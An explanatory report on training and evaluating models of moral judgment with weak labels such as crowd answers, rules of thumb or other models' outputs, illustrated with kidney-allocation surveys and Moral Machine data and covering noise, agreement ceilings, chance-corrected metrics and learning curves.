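# Weak and direct labels in models of ethical judgment: what changes when crowd answers or rules of thumb replace people's own or expert judgments

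## What is a weak moral label, and what is it compared with?

A model of ethical judgment is a computer program that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, such as whether an act is right or wrong, whether it is allowed or forbidden, or which option to choose. Many such models learn from examples. Developers collect situations, label each one with a verdict, and train the program to reproduce the labels. Asking the people whose judgment matters is slow and expensive, so developers often take labels from a cheaper source, such as online workers, a rule of thumb or another model. This report examines how that substitution affects the model.

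Two patients need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. Patient A is 30 and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. Patient B is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has any other major health problem. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 paid online workers to choose between these two patients and between other pairs like them. A label for the pair is "A" or "B", and there are at least five ways to get one.

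One way to get a label is to ask a respondent and record the answer. Steed and Williams (2020), who reanalysed the survey in *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making*, quote a typical explanation from a respondent whose label is A: "I always chose the younger patient", with drinking as the tie-breaker.

Pooling all the respondents and keeping the majority answer also gives A, but by a small margin. The scores that Freedman and colleagues fitted to the answers imply that a randomly chosen respondent would pick A about 60% of the time.

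An ethicist's verdict is harder to predict. Freedman and colleagues collected none, and published positions differ. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) summarises one influential proposal, by Persad and co-authors, which accepts both priority for the young and lotteries. *Lottery or Triage?*, a study of public preferences, reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic an expert panel recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. An ethicist who thought these two patients' prospects similar enough might answer "draw lots", which is not one of the labels.

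A rule needs nobody to look at the pair. "Choose the younger patient" returns A, and "choose the patient who drinks less" returns B.

The last option is to label the pair with another model. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the survey's comparisons to several language models from 2024 and 2025. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes, which makes the label A. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the lighter drinker just as rigidly, which makes it B.

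### Learning from labelled cases

Supervised training adjusts a program to make its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, called the training set. A program that chooses its output from a fixed list of answers, such as A or B, is a classifier. It can be written as a function *f* that maps a description *x* to an answer *f(x)*. Training tries to minimize the average loss over the examples, where the loss measures how far *f(x)* is from the label *y*.

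A classifier can match its training labels by memorising them, so developers score it on labelled cases kept out of training, called the held-out test set. In one experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used the answers of 132 people who had each judged 40 kidney cases. They trained on the first 30 answers from each person (3,960 in all) and tested on the last 10 (1,320). Because the same people supplied both sets, the test score measures how well a model predicts new choices by these 132 people, but not how well it would predict other people's choices.

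Training labels and test labels can come from different sources. Steed and Williams trained on labels from rules and tested on what respondents had chosen. The reference label is the one used to score a model, whatever its source. If a developer takes both the training and reference labels from one flawed source, the test cannot expose the flaw, because repeating it raises the model's score.

### Direct labels and weak labels

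A direct label is a person's own answer, for a given case, to the question the model is meant to answer. A weak label is an easier-to-obtain substitute for the label the developer wants, and the developer knows or suspects that the two differ in some cases. Whether a label is direct or weak depends on what the model is meant to answer.

Other terms describe where a label comes from. A crowd label comes from paid online workers or website visitors without special training, and usually combines several people's answers. An expert label comes from people with relevant training, such as ethicists, clinicians or trained coders. A heuristic label comes from a computer applying a rule of thumb, with no person judging the case.

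Whether a label is weak depends on what it is used to predict as well as where it came from. An online worker's answer is a direct label if the goal is to predict what that worker would choose, but a weak label if the goal is to predict what a panel of transplant ethicists would choose.

Papers differ on whether crowd answers are weak labels or the standard against which weak labels are compared. In *The Weak Supervision Landscape*, Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues (2022) count any imperfect observed label as weak and contrast it with an unobserved "clean" label. Their early example of a weak source is non-expert workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) and *Snorkel* (2017), two papers on learning from cheap labels, also list crowd labels among the weak sources. Steed and Williams, however, treat the choices of Mechanical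 Turk workers as "ground truth" and the rules as the weak substitute. In *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) also use crowd judgments as the target for prediction in their ETHICS dataset, a collection of over 130,000 short moral scenarios. An accuracy of 80% may therefore mean very different things in two of these papers.

Even a direct label can be unreliable. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of how lay people think about kidney allocation, questions the assumption that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) points out that earlier studies of such choices looked only at strict preferences, and studies indecision instead. A survey with only two options records a preference even when the respondent has none and would rather flip a coin.

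People accept weak labels mainly because direct labels cost too much. Freedman and colleagues paid each worker one dollar for 28 choices, or under four cents a choice. At one scenario a minute, an ethicist would need more than 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to label a dataset the size of ETHICS once. Some questions require knowledge that few people have, and those people charge more. *Strength from Weakness* gives the example of doctors and medical students who label the same medical images. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of how developers build datasets, describes the main difficulty of labelling as balancing quality, quantity and money. Enough money to hire enough experts would mostly solve the problem. Rules could save the most, since a rule costs the same to write whether it covers a hundred cases or a million.

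### Three meanings of "ground truth"

A weak label falls short of some standard. Researchers usually call that standard "ground truth", and they mean at least three different things by the term.

Often they mean what these respondents chose. Steed and Williams use this sense, which has a great practical advantage because the answers exist and anyone can count how often a model matches them. But the result then depends on who happened to answer. Freedman and colleagues warn that their workers may not represent the general population, and they do not advocate using the resulting priorities in a real kidney exchange without involving medical experts and other stakeholders.

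Elsewhere "ground truth" means what qualified judges would agree on, which can differ widely from popular opinion. Krütli and colleagues surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland about principles for allocating scarce medical resources. For donor organs, 83.8% of lay respondents rated "sickest first" as fair, and 69.5% rated a waiting list as fair. Persad and co-authors reject both principles as morally unjustifiable. General practitioners rated a third principle, prognosis, highest, with 79.7% calling it fair.

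A developer who wants labels from qualified judges has to decide who qualifies, and then find out whether those judges agree. Other ethicists dispute Persad's position, and clinical training may not help with every part of the question. Freedman and colleagues doubt, for instance, that such training helps anyone judge how much it should matter whether a patient has small children.

The third meaning is what a stated rule implies. Swiss law on organ allocation, as Krütli and colleagues describe it, gives first priority to patients whose lives are at immediate risk without the organ and second priority to those with the greatest expected medical benefit, with waiting time among the tie-breakers. Under this standard, a label is correct if it follows from the regulation and the facts of the case, even if every respondent dislikes the result. The kidney survey gives too few facts to apply the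 Swiss rule. Dickerson and colleagues told their models that a patient who does not get the kidney stays on dialysis and is likely to die within a year, and they report that their description mirrors the one human participants read. This applies to both patients, so urgency does not separate them, and the profiles give neither an estimate of medical benefit nor a waiting time.

A rule can therefore be either a heuristic or a standard. "Choose the younger patient" is a heuristic when it stands in for respondents' answers, and we can then count its mistakes. If a hospital adopted it as policy, the rule would be the standard, and its output would by definition be what the policy requires.

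Moral realists think there is a further fact about who ought to get the kidney. On their view, respondents' answers, ethicists' judgments and regulations are at best evidence about that fact, and all three could be wrong at once. Critics deny that there is such a fact, or that anyone could check a label against it.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make the second point against Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of crowd judgments. They recall a contest, reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can verify, so treating the two alike is a category error. They add that in parts of Europe a majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and that a model trained on crowd judgments could learn those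 views.

The Roma example is consistent with moral realism, since a majority can be wrong about a fact too. The ox comparison undermines a narrower claim, that averaging more answers brings a label closer to what is right. More answers bring the label closer to the group's average opinion, but it takes a separate argument to show that this opinion is close to what is right.

Most experimenters avoid the dispute by predicting the judgments of a named group. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to predict "widespread moral judgments" among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and they discarded scenarios on which their workers disagreed. Dickerson and colleagues compare models with the distribution of answers in their human samples and do not claim that there is a single correct outcome. Talat and colleagues argue that this approach does not fully avoid the dispute, because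 a program that gives its users moral verdicts is prescriptive even if its developers meant only to describe. They seem right about how people would use such a program, but whether a model predicts a group's answers is still an empirical question that researchers can answer without settling metaethics.

### Random and systematic error

Once the reference label is fixed, one can count the errors in the weak labels, but it also matters whether those errors are random or systematic. Random errors follow no pattern in the cases, while systematic errors recur on cases of the same kind, so a model can learn them.

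In a hypothetical example, a respondent chooses between two patients in each of ten pairs. Each pair has a 30-year-old and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. In pairs 1 to 7, the younger patient also rarely drinks, and the respondent chooses the younger (Y). In pairs 8 to 10, the younger patient drinks heavily and has skin cancer in remission, and the respondent chooses the older (O). Weak labels for these pairs could come from two sources. One is a clerk who copies the respondent's answers and makes three mistakes, unrelated to who the patients are. The other is the rule "choose the younger patient", which gives Y every time.

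| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's choice | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | O | O | O |
| Clerk's copy | Y | **O** | Y | Y | **O** | Y | Y | O | **Y** | O |
| "Choose the younger patient" | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | **Y** | **Y** | **Y** |

Both weak labels are right seven times out of ten. If we scale the example up to 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, we can train a classifier that returns the more common label for each kind of pair. On the 3,000 pairs of the second kind, the clerk gives about 2,100 O labels and 900 Y labels, so a classifier trained on the clerk's labels returns O, which is correct. It is right on every pair, although 30% of its training labels were wrong. The rule labels all 3,000 of those pairs Y, so a classifier trained on the rule's labels gets all of them wrong.

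Freedman and colleagues provide a real example of the second kind of pair. Their fitted scores imply that about two thirds of respondents would prefer the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks to the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. A rule based only on age goes against the majority every time that pair comes up.

Poyiadzi and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction. Write *X* for the case, *Y* for the correct label and *Ỹ* for the weak one. Errors are independent of the case when

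P(*Ỹ* | *X*, *Y*) = P(*Ỹ* | *Y*),

that is, when knowing the details of the case tells you nothing more about the chance of a mistake once you know the correct answer. The clerk meets this condition and the rule does not.

Errors that depend on the case do not always mislead a classifier. If the clerk slipped on 10% of easy pairs and 30% of hard ones, the correct label would still be the more common one for both kinds, and a classifier with enough examples could still learn it. With two possible answers, more examples stop being enough when the weak label is wrong more than half the time on some recognisable kind of case. Random errors can also mislead a classifier when it has few examples. With only ten pairs to learn from, the clerk's three slips could easily do so, but more data would fix the problem.

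Crowd labels can contain both random errors and shared ones. If five workers each mislabel 30% of cases at random, their majority vote is wrong on only about 16%. But *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* notes that labelers may misread instructions that seem clear to the person who designed them. If all five workers take "who should get the kidney?" to mean "who is more likely to survive the operation?", majority voting won't correct the mistake.

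## How is a model's agreement with human moral judgment measured?

A developer can measure how much weak labels reduce a model's agreement with human judgment by training two copies of the model on the same cases, one with weak labels and one with direct labels, and then testing both against direct labels for new cases. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any gap between the two scores comes from the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues used this kind of design to compare factual labels with people's judgments about whether someone broke a rule.

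The developer can also test both copies on weak labels, which makes four scores in all.

| | Tested on weak labels | Tested on direct labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on weak labels** | Shows how well the model copies the weak source, mistakes included. Cannot show whether it matches people's judgments. | Shows how well the model predicts people's judgments. Cannot show, on its own, how much of the error comes from the labels. |
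| **Trained on direct labels** | Shows mainly how far the two kinds of label differ. A low score may mean that the model is right and the weak labels are wrong. | Shows what this model can do with direct labels. Cannot show how it would do without them. |

The hypothetical respondent agreed with "choose the younger patient" on 70% of pairs. With enough examples, a model trained on the rule's labels scores 100% on those labels and 70% on the respondent's choices, while a model trained on the respondent's choices scores the reverse. A developer who could test only on the rule's labels would therefore prefer the wrong model, because the one trained on the rule would score 30 points higher.

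Developers often have only one source of labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a non-moral classifier, Laya, whose training and test labels came from the same generator. Laya scored 90.2% against those test labels and 89.6% against labels from an independent labeller, so the shared source had barely raised its score. But the two sets of test labels agreed on 97.3% of the items, so the score could not have risen much. The increase could be much larger if the labels came from a moral rule that misses 30% of cases.

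Training both copies on the same cases isolates the effect of label quality, but it doesn't account for the main advantage of weak labels, which is that a developer can afford far more of them. Learning curves, described below, show the effect of quantity.

### When the test labels contain mistakes

Direct labels contain slips too, since people sometimes click on the wrong patient. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the reference labels is wrong, independently of the model. The model matches a reference label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

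observed agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *a* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.10, the observed agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A developer who knows *e* can calculate *a* as (observed agreement − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which in this example is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90.

Independent mistakes lower the scores of good models but don't change how the models rank, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A perfect model would score 0.90 in this example, still above 0.82. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a related result for any number of possible answers. If mistakes depend only on the correct answer, and the correct answer remains the most likely label, the best classifier still has the highest expected accuracy on the faulty labels.

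Collecting more test cases also makes up for the lost precision. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed that labeling mistakes are independent and occur at a known rate, then worked out how many error-prone test labels give the same precision as one perfect label. They call the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. In the example above, the standard variance formula gives about 2.6.

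All of this fails when the model makes the same mistakes as the test labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that matches them exactly scores 1.00 although its true accuracy is 0.90, while a perfect model scores only 0.90. If the model is also wrong on 10% of cases, observed agreement can range from 0.80, when its mistakes never coincide with those in the labels, to 1.00, when they always do. When the overlap is unknown, an observed agreement of 0.82 is compatible with any true accuracy from 0.72 to 0.92.

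Labels can thus contain too many errors for testing a model even when they are good enough for training it. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from email users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, including filters trained on that feedback. They accept such labels for training but find them problematic as the standard for testing. If a moral classifier had averaged out its annotators' mistakes, a test against one annotator's answers would likewise count some of its correct verdicts as errors.

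### The agreement ceiling

So far each case has had one correct label. When people disagree about a dilemma, no single answer can match all of them, and the most it can match is the share who gave the majority answer. The agreement ceiling for a test set is the average of these majority shares:

ceiling = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₖ *p*ᵢₖ,

where *n* is the number of dilemmas and *p*ᵢₖ is the share of answers to dilemma *i* that chose option *k*.

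*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to three contested kidney dilemmas, which serve as an example here. The patients differed in five ways, and the table gives two of them.

| Dilemma | Years of life gained (A / B) | Years on waiting list (A / B) | Responses for A | Responses for B | Most a single answer can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
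| 1 | 25 / 20 | 5 / 7 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 10 / 20 | 5 / 3 | 52.9% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 5 / 10 | 7 / 3 | 71.9% | 28.1% | 71.9% |

The ceiling is (63.2 + 52.9 + 71.9)/3 = 62.7%, so a model that scores 62% on these dilemmas has almost nothing left to learn about the group's preferences. The same participants also judged three easy dilemmas, on which more than 99% of responses agreed. Adding these to the test set raises the ceiling to 81.1%, so a benchmark's designers can raise every model's scores by including more easy cases. Hendrycks and colleagues went further by discarding the ETHICS scenarios on which their workers disagreed.

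The ceiling applies when every person's answer counts separately. If the developer first merges the answers into a majority label, the model can score 100%, even on dilemma 2, where the majority is slim. Two papers can therefore report very different accuracies for the same model on the same answers.

Small panels also make the ceiling look higher than it is. If three annotators choose between two labels by flipping coins, they agree unanimously a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 75%. A real panel of three with that average may therefore have no shared opinion.

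### People who change their answers

The people who supply the labels also sometimes answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers analysed the 19 participants in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who had given at least 300 responses. They defined a participant's stability on a pair as the share of times the participant made their more frequent choice.

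On easy pairs, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time or more. On the contested pairs, they departed from it 5–10% of the time in Study One and 12–14% in Study Two, though the paper's abstract gives a range of around 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

The inconsistency seems to come from close calls rather than carelessness. On dilemma 2 in the table above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. They were also less stable when their answers to other pairs implied that the two patients had similar priority.

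People don't always give the same answer to the same dilemma, which limits the accuracy of even a model that predicts each person's answers separately. Average stability on the three contested dilemmas was 86.7%, so a model that had learned each participant's usual choice would match about 87% of responses, compared with at most 62.7% for a model that gives everyone the same answer. Of the single-answer model's error on these dilemmas, about 24 percentage points come from disagreement between people and another 13 from individuals changing their answers.

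*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability and linked it to model error. The 404 people it analysed had each completed at least three of five sessions, and on average they changed their answers to repeated kidney dilemmas 6–20% of the time. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were stable on both counts. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but in every group of people it made more errors than the individual networks.

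Some of this instability may come from people reconsidering their answers rather than from noise. Two participants in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A later answer is arguably the better reference label if the person has reconsidered, but the worse one if they are just tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, are a poor guide to why an answer changed. A developer who repeats some test dilemmas can measure how often answers change, though it may take an interview to find out why.

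### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement flatters a model when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each source answered at random while keeping its own proportions of each answer. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

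The ten hypothetical pairs from the previous section show the effect of correcting for chance agreement. The respondent chose the younger patient seven times and the older three times. The clerk's careless copy had six "younger" and four "older", and it matched the respondent on seven pairs. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so κ = (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.35. The rule "choose the younger patient" also matched on seven pairs. But it always gives the same answer, so its chance agreement is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 and its κ is 0.

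Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two unordered answers and two sources, *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of all labels differ. The respondent and the clerk together gave 13 "younger" and 7 "older" labels, so *D*ₑ = (2 × 13 × 7)/(20 × 19) = 0.48 and α = 1 − 0.30/0.48 = 0.37.

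| Compared with the respondent | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's copy | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| "Choose the younger patient" | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Alpha is negative for the rule because it pools the rule's and the respondent's labels as if the two were interchangeable annotators, and they disagree slightly more often than two labels drawn at random from that pool would. Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing answers and ordered scales such as "slightly wrong" to "very wrong", so it is useful for crowd data. Neither number measures whether the rule or the respondent is right.

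### Comparing distributions of answers

When people disagree about a dilemma, a developer may want the model to reproduce the split in opinion instead of giving only the majority answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures this by asking a language model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. It then takes the absolute difference between the share of people who called the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. A developer can also train a model on the human shares, which are called soft labels.

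This measure can reverse a ranking based on agreement. On the three kidney dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority answer is at distances of 0.37, 0.47 and 0.28 from the human shares, an average of 0.37. A model that flips a coin averages 0.13, so it looks much closer to human opinion although it has learned nothing about the dilemmas. On each easy dilemma, its distance would be about 0.49, which would reveal the failure. Dickerson and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which language models may appear aligned on clear cases but diverge sharply on contested ones. An average over both kinds of case can hide either problem, so it makes sense to report the two kinds separately.

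### How many direct labels is a weak set worth?

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of labels it learned from. To value a set of weak labels, a developer draws the curve for direct labels and finds the point at which it reaches the accuracy of the model trained on the weak set. If that happens at 500 direct labels, the weak set is worth about 500 direct labels for that model and task. (The performance gap recovered, another way to summarise such a comparison, places a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels on a scale between that supervisor and a fully supervised strong model.)

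Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, give a simple model of where the curves meet. Suppose the error of a model trained on *n* direct labels is α*n*^(−β) + ε, where ε is error that no amount of data removes, and α and β are constants for the task (this α has nothing to do with Krippendorff's). Suppose also that a very large weak set leaves an error of δ + ε, where δ comes from the weak source's systematic mistakes. The two are equal at

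*n*\* = (α/δ)^(1/β).

If α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, matching the weak set takes 100 direct labels. Halving δ raises the number to 400, so improving the weak source can save a lot of direct labelling.

More data can overcome random errors, so their effect is calculated differently. Under the formula in Xu and colleagues, if two answers are equally common, a label with a 10% chance of random error is worth about 0.53 of a direct label, and one with a 30% chance is worth about 0.12. By that estimate, 10,000 labels with the clerk's 30% error rate would be worth roughly 1,200 direct ones.

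The number of direct labels needed to match weak labels varies widely between tasks. *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), a case study of content classifiers in industry, reports that matching the weakly trained classifiers took roughly 80,000 hand-labelled examples on one task and 12,000 on another. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained only on direct labels with models trained on the output of hand-written rules, with or without further training on the same direct labels. On four of six older text-classification tasks, the models trained only on direct labels caught up with fewer than 200 labels. On two of the paper's newer tasks, which had 31 and 77 possible answers, they needed more than 1,000. The newer tasks may be closer to what companies do with rules, but a moral classifier with two possible answers looks more like the older ones.

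Adding weak labels can lower accuracy once there are enough expert labels. Xu and colleagues trained medical-image classifiers on expert labels plus labels from a general biomedical model. The extra labels helped up to about 100 expert labels on one dataset, 20–50 on another and 250–500 on a third, but lowered accuracy above those numbers. On two of the three datasets, the labelling model's systematic mistakes did more damage than random mistakes at the same rate. They did less damage on the other dataset, because crude labels of "normal" or "abnormal" still carried some information about specific diseases.

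None of these experiments used moral judgments, so their results don't show how many ethicists' verdicts a crowd dataset is equivalent to. But the same method applies to moral judgments, and a few hundred direct labels are enough to start plotting the curve.

### Verdicts and reasons

Every measure so far compares verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) also compared the reasons given for them. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven language models. For the parts on everyday morality, duties and justice, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists, which included ten moral principles such as avoiding harm and keeping promises.

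Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items. Individual annotators agreed with each other's verdicts 88.1% of the time. The paper also gives chance-corrected figures of 0.849–0.857 for these models and 0.755 for the annotators. These figures aren't comparable, although they make the models look far more consistent with people than people are with each other. They use different statistics, and working backwards from them gives a chance agreement of about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for the annotators.

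The reasons matched less well. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both parties chose by the number that either chose. The overlap between people and models averaged 0.350 for everyday morality and 0.235 for duties. The overlap between two human annotators was only 0.420 and 0.265, so most of the mismatch would remain if another person replaced the model.

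The better evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one item, the question is whether someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so some of this difference could reflect how a few people read the instructions.

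In *Beyond Verdicts*, the philosophers Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar conclude that evaluation should move away from verdicts. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that test the moral competence of language models, all but one evaluated verdicts, while 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no correct verdict to match. They would rather check whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

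Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, add an analogy with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at maths. They instead have a model identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgment and say what further information it would need. On published scenarios, none of six language models did significantly worse than lay people on any of these tasks. On new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

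Many applications need only a verdict. A program that breaks ties between kidney patients has to choose one of them, and a moderation filter has to remove a post or leave it up. If a program's verdicts are right on the cases it will handle, better reasons seem to add little. A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues report that none of the papers they surveyed tested whether the two were connected.

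Judging reasons does not avoid the problem of weak labels either, because the labels can still come from a crowd, now answering a question that is probably harder than the original one. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, 590 online workers decided which of two answers showed better moral reasoning, and on average 72.4% of raters sided with the majority. With eight raters choosing at random, that average would be about 64%.

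The reply depends on the test cases resembling the cases the model will be used on. If they don't, a model that rejects an excuse because it mentions a stolen car may wrongly accept an equally irrelevant excuse that mentions no crime. The developer can detect that from verdicts too, by writing such an excuse and checking whether the model still rejects it. For a classifier that only gives verdicts, varied test cases with direct labels seem a better use of money than grading explanations. Grading explanations makes more sense for a system that gives moral advice, because people rely on its explanations as well as its verdicts.

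## Can rules of thumb replace people's answers to moral dilemmas?

Rules of thumb are the cheapest weak labels, and Steed and Williams measured how much accuracy a developer loses by using them. They used two existing sets of answers, one from the kidney survey and the other from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. In both tests, they used rules to produce the training labels and took people's own choices as the reference labels. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on people's choices.

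### From a rule to a training label

The developer first asks people affected by the decision which rules they follow and, if possible, has them rank the rules. The developer then writes each rule as a labelling function, a small program that labels a case or abstains, and checks with each person that the program does what they meant. Next, the developer runs every function on a large set of cases and merges the resulting labels into one per case. Finally, the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the merged labels.

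Steed and Williams wrote out one of their functions in slides for a workshop talk. It counts the people who survive if the car intervenes and those who survive if it doesn't, then returns the option with more survivors. The rule "Choose the younger patient" is just as short, and it abstains when both patients are the same age.

Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, define the two properties that matter most. If a function λ returns −1 or 1 as its label and 0 when it abstains, its coverage is

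*l* = P(λ(*x*) ≠ 0),

and its accuracy is

α = P(λ(*x*) = *y* | λ(*x*) ≠ 0),

so abstaining doesn't count as a mistake. They also derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the merged labels, which suggests ranking functions by (2α − 1)*l*. A rule that is right 90% of the time but applies to only 10% of cases scores 0.08. A mediocre rule that is right 60% of the time and applies to 80% of cases scores 0.16, so it contributes more.

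The final classifier in Steed and Williams's tests is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Training a classifier on the rules' labels makes sense because it can learn to answer cases where every rule abstains.

### Three ways to merge the votes

The simplest way to combine the rules' votes is to take the majority among the rules that don't abstain. This method gives a rule that is nearly always right the same weight as one that is barely better than chance, and it can produce a tie.

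When people have ranked the rules, an alternative is to weight each rule's vote by its popularity, so that the answer with the larger total weight wins. A Borda count gives a rule more points the higher a person ranks it. In the usual version with six rules, first place is worth five points, second place four, and so on. Steed and Williams coded each kidney respondent's explanation as a ranking and averaged the points. "Choose the younger patient" averaged 3.42, "choose the patient who drinks less" 2.71, and "choose the patient with no other health issues" 2.10. The three opposite rules, such as "choose the older patient", averaged 0.19 or less.

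A generative model needs no rankings and no labelled cases. It works out each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree with one another. Suppose three rules always vote, are right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(rules 1 and 2 agree) = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

Writing *a* = 2α − 1 for how far a rule is above chance simplifies this to

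2 × P(rules 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *a*₁*a*₂.

Three rules give three equations of this kind with three unknowns. If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time. Rules 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

The model that Boecking and colleagues describe fits all the votes at once and allows for abstentions, but it assumes that the rules err independently. Steed and Williams used Bach and colleagues' generative model only to break ties in the majority vote.

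### What the two tests found

A Moral Machine session consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, the visitor chooses which of two groups to save. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, and may include doctors, athletes, criminals, pregnant women, dogs and cats. Steed and Williams kept only votes from complete sessions. They reduced each dilemma to counts of broader types, such as how many young, female or law-abiding characters each choice would save. They also wrote 16 rules, including "save doctors" and "do not hit the pedestrians if they are crossing legally". About 140,000 dilemmas had missing values, which they filled in with the median.

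For the kidney survey they used the three common rules from respondents' own explanations. When a rule applied, it matched respondents' choices 83.2% of the time for age, 78.8% for drinking and 61.0% for other health problems. (The shares that Freedman and colleagues published imply about 84%, 78% and 66%. The reason for the gap on the third rule is unclear.)

| | Moral Machine | Kidney survey |
|---|---|---|
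| Respondents | 51,211 | 289 |
| Decisions | 1,544,920 | 8,092 (28 pairs each) |
| Rules | 16 | 3 |
| Trained on merged rule labels | 66.8% | 81.1% |
| Rule votes weighted by popularity | not tested | 85.6% |
| Trained on people's choices | 69.8% | 86.0% |
| Another published method | about 75% | 85.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, because both sets of reference labels are balanced. On Moral Machine, direct labels improved on guessing by 19.8 percentage points and the rules by 16.8, or about 85% as much. On the kidney survey, the unweighted rules gave 86% of the improvement that direct labels gave, and the weighted rules gave 99%.

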